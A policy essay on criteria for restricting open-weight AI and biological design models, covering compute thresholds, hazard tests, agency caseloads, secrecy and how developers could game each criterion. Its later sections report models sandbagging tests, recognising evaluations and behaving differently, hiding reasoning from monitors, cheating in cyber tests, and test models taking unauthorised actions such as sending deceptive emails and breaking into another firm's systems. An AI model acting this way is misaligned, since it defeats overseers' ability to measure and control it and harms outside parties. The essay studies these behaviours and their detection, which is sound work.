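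Model 4 is new, so the authority would learn almost nothing about its hazard from the literature. The developer's paper would show that the model can write sequences as long as a genome, but not whether any of them would be harmful. The decision would depend on the burden of proof, much as it does for chat models. The authority would allow Model 4's release if it had to prove danger. If it could demand proof of safety instead, it would block Model 4 and most other general genome models, because their developers could not supply that proof without laboratory work that nobody wants them to do.

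## Caseload, timing and secrecy

Somebody would have to rate Model 4 and every tool like it, and the amount of work depends on how the law states its criterion. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares two ways of stating one. A rule, such as a speed limit, gets its content before people act. A standard, such as a ban on reckless driving, gets its content afterwards, when a court or an agency judges what somebody did. Rules usually take more work to write, because the lawmaker has to settle the answers in advance. Standards usually take more work to use, because people have to guess what the law requires and an official has to decide each case.

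A rule is therefore better value when there are many similar cases. Suppose a hazard test with a fixed pass mark for genome design tools cost $5 million to develop and $10,000 per tool to run, while judging each tool individually cost $500,000 to prepare for and $100,000 per tool. The test would be cheaper from the 51st tool onwards. Epoch AI surveyed 1,196 biological models released since September 2024 and put about 13 per cent in the category that includes genome design, which is at least 75 a year. At that rate and these invented prices, the test would pay for itself in about eight months.

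Kaplow treats how simple a law is and when its content is set as separate questions, so a rule can be complicated. A compute threshold is a simple rule. A hazard test with a published pass mark would be a complicated one, and a phrase such as "meaningful counterfactual uplift" remains a standard until somebody writes that test. Nobody can write it yet, because experts have not agreed on a pass mark for tools like Model 4. The cases are also less alike than assumed in the arithmetic. A program that designs gene-therapy viruses and one that predicts the effects of mutations would probably need different tests.

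A compute threshold took little work to write, but some of that work has to be repeated every few years as training methods improve.

### Counting the cases

By April 2025 about 30 public models had used more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and two more than 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how these counts will grow, based on projections of how much compute developers will have and how they will divide it between large and small training runs. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 (90 per cent interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). That averages about 37 new models a year above the lower threshold and 21 above the higher one, with fewer in the early years.

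Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects faster growth. Its median estimate is about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by the start of 2030, an average of nearly 70 new models a year. The low and high scenarios for 2030 are 61 and 528 models, so an agency hiring staff for that year would be uncertain of its caseload by a factor of more than eight.

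Both forecasts leave out versions that other people have modified and count only models that are notable for some reason, such as cost or citations. This matters most for low thresholds. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, and fewer than half were notable.

The authority could keep its workload steady by tying the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expect a threshold at a tenth of the largest run to cover a median of 14 to 16 models a year until 2028. But one developer's duties would then depend on the size of other developers' training runs. The largest run on Epoch AI's list in mid-2025 was xAI's Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6×10^26 FLOP. A tenth of that is 4.6×10^25, so Model 1, at 4×10^25, would fall below the threshold and could be published freely.

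The caseload in biology is much bigger. The 1,196 models in Epoch AI's survey appeared in less than two years, or at least 600 a year. About 23 per cent had open weights, so an authority that ruled only on the publication of weights would have about 140 cases a year. Both annual figures are probably too low, partly because the survey left out some papers behind paywalls.

No one seems to have published the cost of assessing a biological design tool. The table therefore assumes that checking a declared compute figure takes one person two days, assessing a model's hazard takes two specialists a month, and each assessor works 44 weeks a year.

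| Models to judge | New cases a year | Assessors needed to check compute | Assessors needed to assess hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| General models within a factor of ten of the largest run | 15 | 0.1 | 3 |
| General models above 10^26 FLOP | 21 | 0.2 | 4 |
| General models above 10^25 FLOP | 37 | 0.3 | 7 |
| Biological models with open weights | 140 | 1.3 | 25 |
| All biological models | 600 | 5.5 | 109 |

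An agency with 20 assessors could check every compute figure in the table and still test all the general models above 10^25. Most of those models would never need a decision on open release, since the leading companies keep most of their largest models on their own servers. But the agency would have too many biological models to handle. Even if all 20 assessors worked on nothing else, they could spend only about a week and a half on each one, or about six weeks if they tested only those with open weights.

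Two specialists for a month may be more than a simple tool needs, but is certainly too little for laboratory work. METR put the cost of one laboratory trial of a chat model at $1.9 million. If a laboratory study of a design tool cost the same, 140 a year would cost about $270 million.

A quick screen would greatly reduce the number of full assessments. Suppose one person spends half a day on each of the 140 open models and refers 13 in every 57 for full assessment, the share of leading tools that the Global Risk Index rated red. The agency would then do about 32 full assessments a year, which is work for six people. The true share should be lower, because the Index rated only leading tools. But half a day allows little more than reading the developer's paper, so the screen would miss a dangerous tool whose paper did not make the danger obvious.

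A compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP creates little work partly because no known biological model reaches it. All of them, including Model 4, would be released without the authority's review.

### Getting an answer before publication

A developer has to plan its compute before training starts, so the authority can ask for the figure then. A big training run takes months, which gives the authority time to arrange for testers and secure computers for the finished model. The early figure is useful for this even if the authority bases no decision on it alone.

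Early notice is less useful for biological tools because their training is much shorter. At 50 per cent utilisation, 1,000 H100 chips could train Model 4 in a little over three weeks. A month-long assessment by two specialists would take longer than the training.

Breadth and hazard tests can't be run until there is a model to test. The authority could test a half-trained version for an early warning, but post-training can change a model's abilities a great deal, so the result might not hold for the finished model. When the White House briefed companies on its new voluntary testing scheme in August 2026, it reportedly encouraged them to hand over models as close to release as possible. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes a government review of up to 30 days before release, which is long enough for existing benchmarks but only about half the length of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial.

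An answer that arrives after the weights are public is no use, so the developer has to wait for one, and the wait depends on the queue. If the 20 assessors had to do full assessments of all 140 open biological models, each year they would finish 110 and fall another 30 behind. A new tool would have about 14 weeks of work ahead of it after one year and about 28 after two.

The law would have to say what happens when the authority misses its deadline. If developers may publish after 30 days without an answer, a backlog would lead to some hazardous models being released before they are fully tested. If developers must wait for an answer, harmless tools are delayed, and most of the people waiting would be university researchers. A compute check avoids this choice because it takes two days' work per model, which is unlikely to create a queue.

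Results also go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems, and recommends that every finding state the conditions under which it holds. Published weights stay the same, but what people can do with them changes, and the authority can judge them only once.

### Criteria that developers cannot read

Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to act as a law intends if they can easily find out, before they act, how it applies to them. A published compute threshold makes this easy. The developer of Model 1 can calculate that its compute is four times the EU's threshold. If it disagrees with the authority about whether to count synthetic data, the two can argue over the same numbers.

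Information about hazard is harder to publish. A public list of the most dangerous tools would help anyone looking for one, which is presumably why the Global Risk Index does not name its red tools. Epoch AI removed the safeguard information from its published database of biological models and asks people with a legitimate interest to request that information. Test questions also have to stay secret, because a developer could train its model on them.

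The American government has been much more secretive. The June 2026 executive order made the test for "covered frontier models" classified, and when the agencies finished the wider framework in August, the White House decided not to publish it. According to Axios, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Companies that the White House did not invite to the briefing do not know what the framework contains. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that they would have a complicated choice about whether to opt in.

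Open models are outside the framework, and Axios reports that it includes a clause against reading it as a restriction on released open models. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) found that companies working with open weights were nonetheless unsure whether they could submit a model, or what would follow if they did. Some feared that customers would move to closed models that had the government's approval. The exclusion also leaves out the Chinese open-weight releases that worry Washington most.

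Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, objected that a rulebook only the companies can read does not work. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, called it a de facto licensing regime made in secret. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to hand over key documents.

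A secret threshold combines drawbacks of rules and standards. Officials fix it in advance, as with a rule, so it cannot easily adapt to an unusual model, yet developers still have to guess whether their model will cross it, as with a standard. The scheme is voluntary, so a wrong guess does a company little harm. But if a secret test decided whether a developer could publish its weights, the developer might spend millions on training before learning the answer.

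The developer would also struggle to correct an assessor's mistake if the reason for a restriction were classified. Suppose an assessor restricts a harmless genome tool in the mistaken belief that its developers trained it on viruses that infect humans. The developer could quickly correct the error by showing its data records, but only if it knew the reason for the restriction.

An authority can keep part of a hazard test secret and still give developers fair warning. A driving examiner does not publish the route, but every learner knows what the test covers and how many faults mean a fail. An authority could likewise publish the abilities it tests, some sample questions and the pass mark, and keep the other questions secret. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors, and that they publish a shortened version of each report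 while the company's board, and sometimes the regulator, receives the full one. Appeals could go to reviewers with security clearance. The table above does not include the cost these steps add to a hazard test.

A predictable decision does the public little good if it is wrong. The developer of Model 2 can be certain in advance that no American state's compute threshold applies to the model.

### Who could do the testing

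In the United States the obvious candidate is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which evaluates advanced models. In May 2026 the government signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The centre's position has since weakened. In June the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, 2026). In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported a plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House.

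By November the centre had no permanent leader, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) called it "tiny". According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. A centre in this state could check compute declarations, but it seems unlikely to manage 140 biological tools a year.

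Reviews under the August framework will involve officials from several parts of the administration instead of one agency. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would give the work to a civilian body. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, argues that oversight should happen where people can see and question it.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests both open and closed models, and the work is becoming riskier. During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, Nolan reports. They created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had given them internet access and switched off important safety filters, which is necessary to see the most a model can do. It is now building stronger network controls. In a separate case,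 Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, made a configuration mistake that let a Meta model get onto the internet, where it broke into another firm's systems. Because of such risks, a small agency would need secure facilities as well as assessors.

Private auditors are the second possibility. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, with standards for internal controls to follow in January. This should bring more money and people into auditing. But *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of assurance and puts the best practice of early 2026 at the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level,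 and the top two levels were not yet feasible. Developers could also influence when an assessment took place, what it covered and whether anyone published it.

Its remedies include public disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for staff who move between auditors and developers. It also calls for other ways to pay auditors, so that they depend less on the companies they examine. A release rule would make auditor independence more pressing, because a company would be paying for a verdict on whether it could publish its model.

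Developers could also test their own models, as the leading chat model companies already do, but there are few documented examples in biology. Only 2.3 per cent of the models in Epoch AI's survey, about 28, had a documented test for dangerous capabilities, and 68 per cent of those were leading chat models. That leaves about nine biological tools in nearly two years, including Evo 2. An authority that required test results from all other developers would be asking mostly university groups that have never run such a test, and would have to supply one.

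## Which kind of criterion is harder to game

An authority that relies on a developer's own figures and test results has to consider what the developer would gain if those figures or results were wrong. A developer might game a criterion in several ways, and a check that catches one may miss the others.

### Four kinds of gaming

The developer of Model 1 could falsely report its training compute as 9×10^24 FLOP instead of 4×10^25, or never mention the training run. Any criterion that depends on a developer's declaration is open to false reporting, including one based on training data.

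Redesign means changing the model so that an accurate report puts it on the permitted side of the threshold. Model 2 is an example if its developer chose distillation for that reason. Redesign is often legal, so an authority that knows exactly what happened may still have nothing to punish. Developers can also game changes to the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds*, by Erben and colleagues, points out that if reviews happen on fixed dates, a developer can schedule its training around them, or choose what to disclose beforehand to move the threshold.

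Sandbagging, or underperforming on a test, lowers the score without removing the ability. The developer may arrange it, or the model may do it without anyone intending it. The authority gets the same wrong score either way, but a fine can deter only the developer.

Other people can also modify a model after its release. A developer can leave hazardous material out of the training data, pass the test without deceiving anyone and publish the model, and a stranger can then train the missing ability into it. This becomes gaming if the developer counts on it, for example by publishing a model without one ability while a partner prepares to add it. To punish that, the authority would have to prove that the two had agreed to do so.

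### Who wants a low score

Developers normally want the highest score they can get. When OpenAI published results for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it noted that each score was the maximum at any effort setting. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that this kind of reporting is better for a company's marketing. Models trained to succeed also push scores up. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Britain's AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it examined took banned shortcuts in cyber tests. When asked afterwards whether they had cheated, the models called it wrong less than half the time.

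An inflated score on a hazard test would cause a false alarm, which an authority can correct. Developers usually want high test scores, but a rule that blocks the release of models with high hazard scores gives them a reason to want low ones. Some of the usual protections for tests then stop working. Keeping the questions secret prevents a developer from training a model on the answers, but the developer can lower the model's score without them.

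A company that shows an authority poor reasoning scores will still want to advertise good ones to customers, so the authority can partly check for gaming by comparing the two. This helps much more with a breadth score, which measures abilities customers want, than with a hazard test, since hardly any developer advertises how well its model troubleshoots virus cultures.

### When evasion pays

A simple condition describes the choice. A developer that expects a restriction will evade it when:

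gain from open release > capability lost by evading + (chance of detection × penalty)

All the terms are in money. The gain is how much more the developer expects to earn by publishing the weights than by obeying the restriction and, for example, selling access to the model on its own servers. The capability lost is how much less the published model is worth because of what the developer did to make it meet the criterion. The expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty.

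Every number in the next table is invented. The gain is €20 million throughout, and the penalty, including lost business, is €40 million. The authority restricts any model above a compute threshold, any model above a breadth threshold that uses the harmonic mean, or any model that scores too high on a hazard test. "Expensive" and "cheap" refer to the cost of distillation.

| Criterion and way round it | Capability lost, expensive / cheap (€ million) | Chance of detection | Expected penalty (€ million) | Total, expensive / cheap (€ million) | Does evasion pay? |
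|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line: train a smaller model | 18 / 3 | 10% | 4 | 22 / 7 | Only if distillation is cheap |
| Breadth score: neglect one ability | 3 / 2 | 10% | 4 | 7 / 6 | Yes |
| Hazard test: underperform on purpose | 1 / 1 | 60% | 24 | 25 / 25 | No |

Whether evading the compute threshold is worthwhile depends on how much capability the developer loses. If distillation is expensive, a model small enough to stay under the threshold is much weaker and loses most of its value. Cheap distillation cuts the loss from 18 to 3, and that alone makes evasion worthwhile. Better detection would do little to prevent this. Doubling the chance of detection to 20 per cent would raise the total loss from evasion only from 7 to 11, and in many cases the developer has broken no rule that an inspector could detect.

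Evading the breadth score is profitable either way, because both costs are small. Under the harmonic mean, the developer only has to neglect one ability that users hardly miss. Changing the averaging rule would deter evasion more than changing the price of distillation. Under the arithmetic mean, with a cut-off of 4.0, a model that would otherwise score 6 in every ability would have to drop to 1 in two of them to fall below the cut-off. If that cost €17 million, the total cost of evasion would be €21 million and the developer would comply.

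Only the expected penalty deters developers from gaming the hazard test. A developer loses almost nothing by underperforming on it, because the model still has the ability after publication. The 60 per cent chance of detection assumes testers who have the weights, train the model further and examine it closely. If testers could only ask it questions, they might catch one case in ten. The total would then be 5, and evasion would clearly be worthwhile. The developer would be indifferent between evading and complying at a 47.5 per cent chance of detection. Distillation makes no difference, because a distilled model takes the same test as any other.

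The €40 million penalty is a generous assumption, since the EU can fine a developer with a turnover below €500 million at most €15 million. With only that fine, sandbagging would be profitable even if the authority were certain to detect it, because 1 + 15 is less than 20. Some developers are also outside the authority's reach, so their expected penalty is zero and the hazard test would not deter them. The compute line would remain mostly effective while distillation was expensive, because evading it would gain the developer only €2 million. The cost of weaker training also applies wherever the developer is, without a court having to enforce it.

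The table assumes that the developer values a model that is good at many things. Someone who wanted only the dangerous ability would lose almost nothing by evading a compute threshold, because Model 2 kept that ability with 7.5 per cent of Model 1's compute.

Gaming is easiest with biological design tools, as long as authorities rate them from written descriptions. The developer of Model 4 could write a bland paper without giving up any capability. If the chance of anybody proving bad faith were 5 per cent, the expected cost of evasion would be €2 million.

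### Employees, chips and diesel engines

French labour law adds several duties when a firm reaches 50 employees, including a fuller works council and profit-sharing. The number of firms drops sharply at that size, and many stay at 49. Some of them hire fewer people. Others probably just report fewer, since statisticians have found the clustering much weaker in payroll records than in the tax returns that firms fill in themselves. An observer cannot tell whether any one firm with 49 employees is avoiding the law, but can easily see the cluster. An AI authority could look for the same pattern. If many developers declared between 8×10^24 and 10^25 FLOP and few declared slightly more, it could inspect the ones just below the threshold.

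American export limits on AI chips show how a company can redesign a product to comply with a rule while keeping the capabilities the rule doesn't measure. The limits of October 2022 applied to chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for China, which had slower connections but the same calculating speed. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. A year later the government dropped connection speed from the rule, and Nvidia designed the H20, which calculates far more slowly but has plenty of fast memory and runs trained models well. The government required a licence for that chip too, in April 2025. Each redesign gave up some performance, so the rules had an effect, but each time the chips had been on sale for many months before officials responded. Officials could at least stop further sales of the chips, but they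 could not stop the spread of a model's weights once published.

Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on, instead of redesigning the cars to meet the limit. On the road, some American models emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Cheating did not reduce the cars' performance, as in the last row of the table, and it worked only as long as nobody found out. This went on for years, until researchers drove the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment and measured emissions that did not match the laboratory figures. Volkswagen admitted the cheating in 2015, and the affair has cost the company more than €30 billion.

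Open weights should make this sort of discovery much more likely than if the authority worked alone, because anyone can download the model and measure it in ordinary use. A developer that rigged a hazard test would have to fool every researcher who later examined the model. Unlike Volkswagen's cars, however, an open model cannot be recalled once it has been widely copied, so even a large penalty would come too late to contain it.

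### Models that recognise tests

Language models often recognise tests without anyone designing them to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to do it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a study of a model's internal workings that found signs of test recognition in about 26 per cent of the problems in a widely used programming benchmark and 16 per cent of a test for destructive coding, but in under 1 per cent of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

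Models seem to be recognising tests more often. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Sonnet 5 said significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested. In November it gave figures from a review of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal workings during an automated audit of its behaviour. The reviewers connected recognition of the test to a definite choice by the model in 43 per cent of the transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. These numbers come from a forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which criticises Anthropic for offering almost no estimate of how much recognition changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

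Recognising a test is harmless if the model behaves as it would have anyway, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same after saying that they are being tested. However, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. For Fable 5.1, the figures were 57 and 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial setting, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, the Fable 5.2 result roughly resembles the gap between test and road emissions that exposed Volkswagen's cheating.

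Some testers have already withheld results because models recognised the tests. When Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5, it did not publish full results for one set of extreme scenarios because the model had shown so clearly that it recognised them, according to a passage from the system card quoted by Willison (2025). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions that an outside evaluator later declined, for the same reason, to give any assessment of a model's alignment, meaning whether its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

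Good results also become harder to interpret. In *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026) ran 11 open-weight reasoning models through more than 1,000 scenarios designed to bring out deception, manipulation of tests and similar behaviour. Rates of such behaviour ranged from about 14 to 73 per cent, and newer generations did much better. Kumarage and colleagues suggest that the newer models may be recognising the tests and adapting to them. *The Evaluation Differential* notes that OpenAI's training to reduce scheming cut covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from that awareness.

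Nearly all of this concerns how a model chooses to behave. A domain-hazard test measures what a model can do. When a model recognizes the test, the result is distorted only if the model then does worse than it could. Recognition gives a model the opportunity to sandbag, but it isn't evidence that the model has done so.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how reliably a model can tell that it is being tested and how easy a given test is to recognise. An authority could use it to favour hazard tests that look like ordinary laboratory questions.

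### Finding ability that a model hides

In late 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* concluded that models can sandbag when told to, but said the institute had no evidence of models trying to do so spontaneously, according to *New Frontier AI Trends Report released*, a summary by the law firm CMS. Since then, concern has shifted towards whether anyone would notice a model sandbagging.

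OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model, when instructed to underperform on tests without being caught, succeeded even though OpenAI was monitoring its written reasoning. OpenAI stresses that the conditions were deliberately adversarial, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor on its other tests. But Transformer quotes OpenAI's statement that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". It also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI and is "very worried" that Astra already underperforms on safety-related tasks that it doesn't like.

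Anthropic reported the same month, in its *System card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, that monitoring had found no sandbagging. It added that the model was among the best it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing side tasks unnoticed, which it takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A clean monitoring record is weaker evidence when a model is better at hiding things, so an authority reading the two cards would be right to consider that the absence of findings may reflect the limits of the monitoring as much as the model's behavior.

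*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, can be detected. One team secretly trained some models to underperform on certain tests and left others alone. Some of the models also had unusual but harmless behaviors to make the search harder. A separate team then tried to identify which models were sandbagging, and on which tasks. The study evaluated ten methods, according to the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, but the testers could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the rest.

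*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports in its abstract that a small amount of further training on the task consistently restored a model's full performance, while changing the instructions was unreliable. However, the extra training sometimes also improved models that had not been underperforming on purpose, so a higher score did not prove deliberate underperformance.

That difficulty matters much less than it seems for a decision about open weights, because the authority only needs to know what the model can do once users have trained it further. It should therefore use the higher score, whether or not the model was sandbagging. This also changes the evasion condition, because the authority takes away the gain from sandbagging and no longer depends on the penalty. If testers recovered the hidden ability nine times in ten and the authority never fined anybody, sandbagging would bring the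 developer an average of €2 million, against a cost of €1 million.

The researchers planted the hidden weaknesses themselves, so a model may not respond as well if it underperforms without anyone having designed it to, or if a determined developer has worked on it. Other detection methods look inside the model for signs of deception, but these vary from model to model and generalise poorly, according to a review in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). Both kinds of check need the model's weights, and a developer planning to release the weights openly would find it hard to justify withholding them from testers beforehand.

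None of the methods helps much with design tools. To train Model 4 further on a dangerous task, the testers would need correct examples of that task, and scientists mostly lack those measurements.

### Whether compute or a test is harder to evade

Erben and colleagues count resistance to circumvention among the main advantages of training compute. Less compute limits what a model can do, so a developer who wants a strong model cannot easily avoid the measure. They add that the industry has tended to use the compute saved by better algorithms to train larger models. The argument is convincing for companies competing to build the world's best model, because staying under a compute threshold would mean falling behind. It is much weaker for a developer that would be satisfied with a good open model. Erben and colleagues also say that the relationship between compute and capability holds "under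 the current training paradigm", and distillation is the obvious exception to it.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also favors compute, but because dangerous-capability tests cannot cover failures that nobody has thought of. It argues for a worldwide limit on large training runs, which a developer can't escape by finding a danger that the testers overlooked. The paper proposes using a broad set of capability tests, with a large safety margin, to decide how far to lower the limit as algorithms improve. But developers could then keep the limit too high by sandbagging the tests, since their models would appear to need more compute than they really did.

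The argument for hazard tests is that they measure the danger the law is meant to prevent. A developer can get under a compute line and keep the dangerous ability, but the straightforward way to pass a genuine hazard test is to remove the ability. Suppose removal cost the Model 1 developer €2 million in lost customers. It would keep €18 million of its €20 million without risking detection. Sandbagging would be worth less, about €15 million, even if testers caught only one case in ten. So a hazard test can work with fairly poor detection, provided that removal is cheap.

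That is often not so, because durable removal usually means retraining the model without the hazardous material. If retraining cost €16 million, honest removal would leave the developer with €4 million, and sandbagging against weak testers would look better. An authority could help by publishing well in advance which abilities it tests, so that developers could plan their training data around them. But the tests cover only a safe stand-in for the real harm, so a developer could train away the stand-in and leave much of the rest of the hazardous ability.

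Breadth tests are the easiest to game, because a developer has to weaken only enough abilities to get a model below the cut-off. Burden and colleagues did aim for a design that is difficult to circumvent or manipulate, and a model that really scored badly in most of the four abilities would be of little use.

Combining criteria should make evasion more expensive if a developer has to get past all of them. But if the authority uses compute only to decide which models take the hazard test, a developer can avoid the test by staying below the compute threshold. The test then adds nothing to the cost of evasion, which is still 7 when distillation is cheap.

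The alternative is to restrict a model that fails either criterion. The developer of Model 1 would have to both distil the model and sandbag. It would lose €4 million (3 + 1) in capability, and the authority would have a 1 − (0.9 × 0.4) = 64 per cent chance of catching at least one of the two. The total would be 4 + 25.6, or about €30 million, and the developer would comply. Most of that comes from the hazard test, which alone cost €25 million to evade. If the testers caught only one sandbagging model in ten, the chance of detection would fall to 19 per cent and the total to about €12 million, so combining two weak criteria would still leave a weak rule. The rule would also restrict every large harmless model and require the authority to test every small one, which it cannot afford.

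Random testing below the threshold is a cheaper compromise. If the authority tested a quarter of the small models and blocked the hazardous ones, a developer that used distillation to get under the threshold would still publish three times out of four. A successful release would be worth €17 million (€20 million less the €3 million lost to distillation), or about €13 million on average, against an expected penalty of €4 million. The authority would have to test more than three quarters of the models to make evasion unprofitable, unless it also punished developers for publishing untested models they had reason to think were hazardous.

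Compute is more useful for checking test results than for deciding which models to test. A model trained with 4×10^25 FLOP that scores like one trained with a tenth as much is worth a closer look. In a footnote, Erben and colleagues suggest another check, which requires developers to predict their model's test results before training finishes. Its purpose is to find out whether a developer understands its own model, but a finished model that scored far below the forecast would also be a warning of sandbagging. A developer planning to cheat could lower its forecast, but it would have to do so before it knew how good the model would be, and it might have given its investors a higher one.
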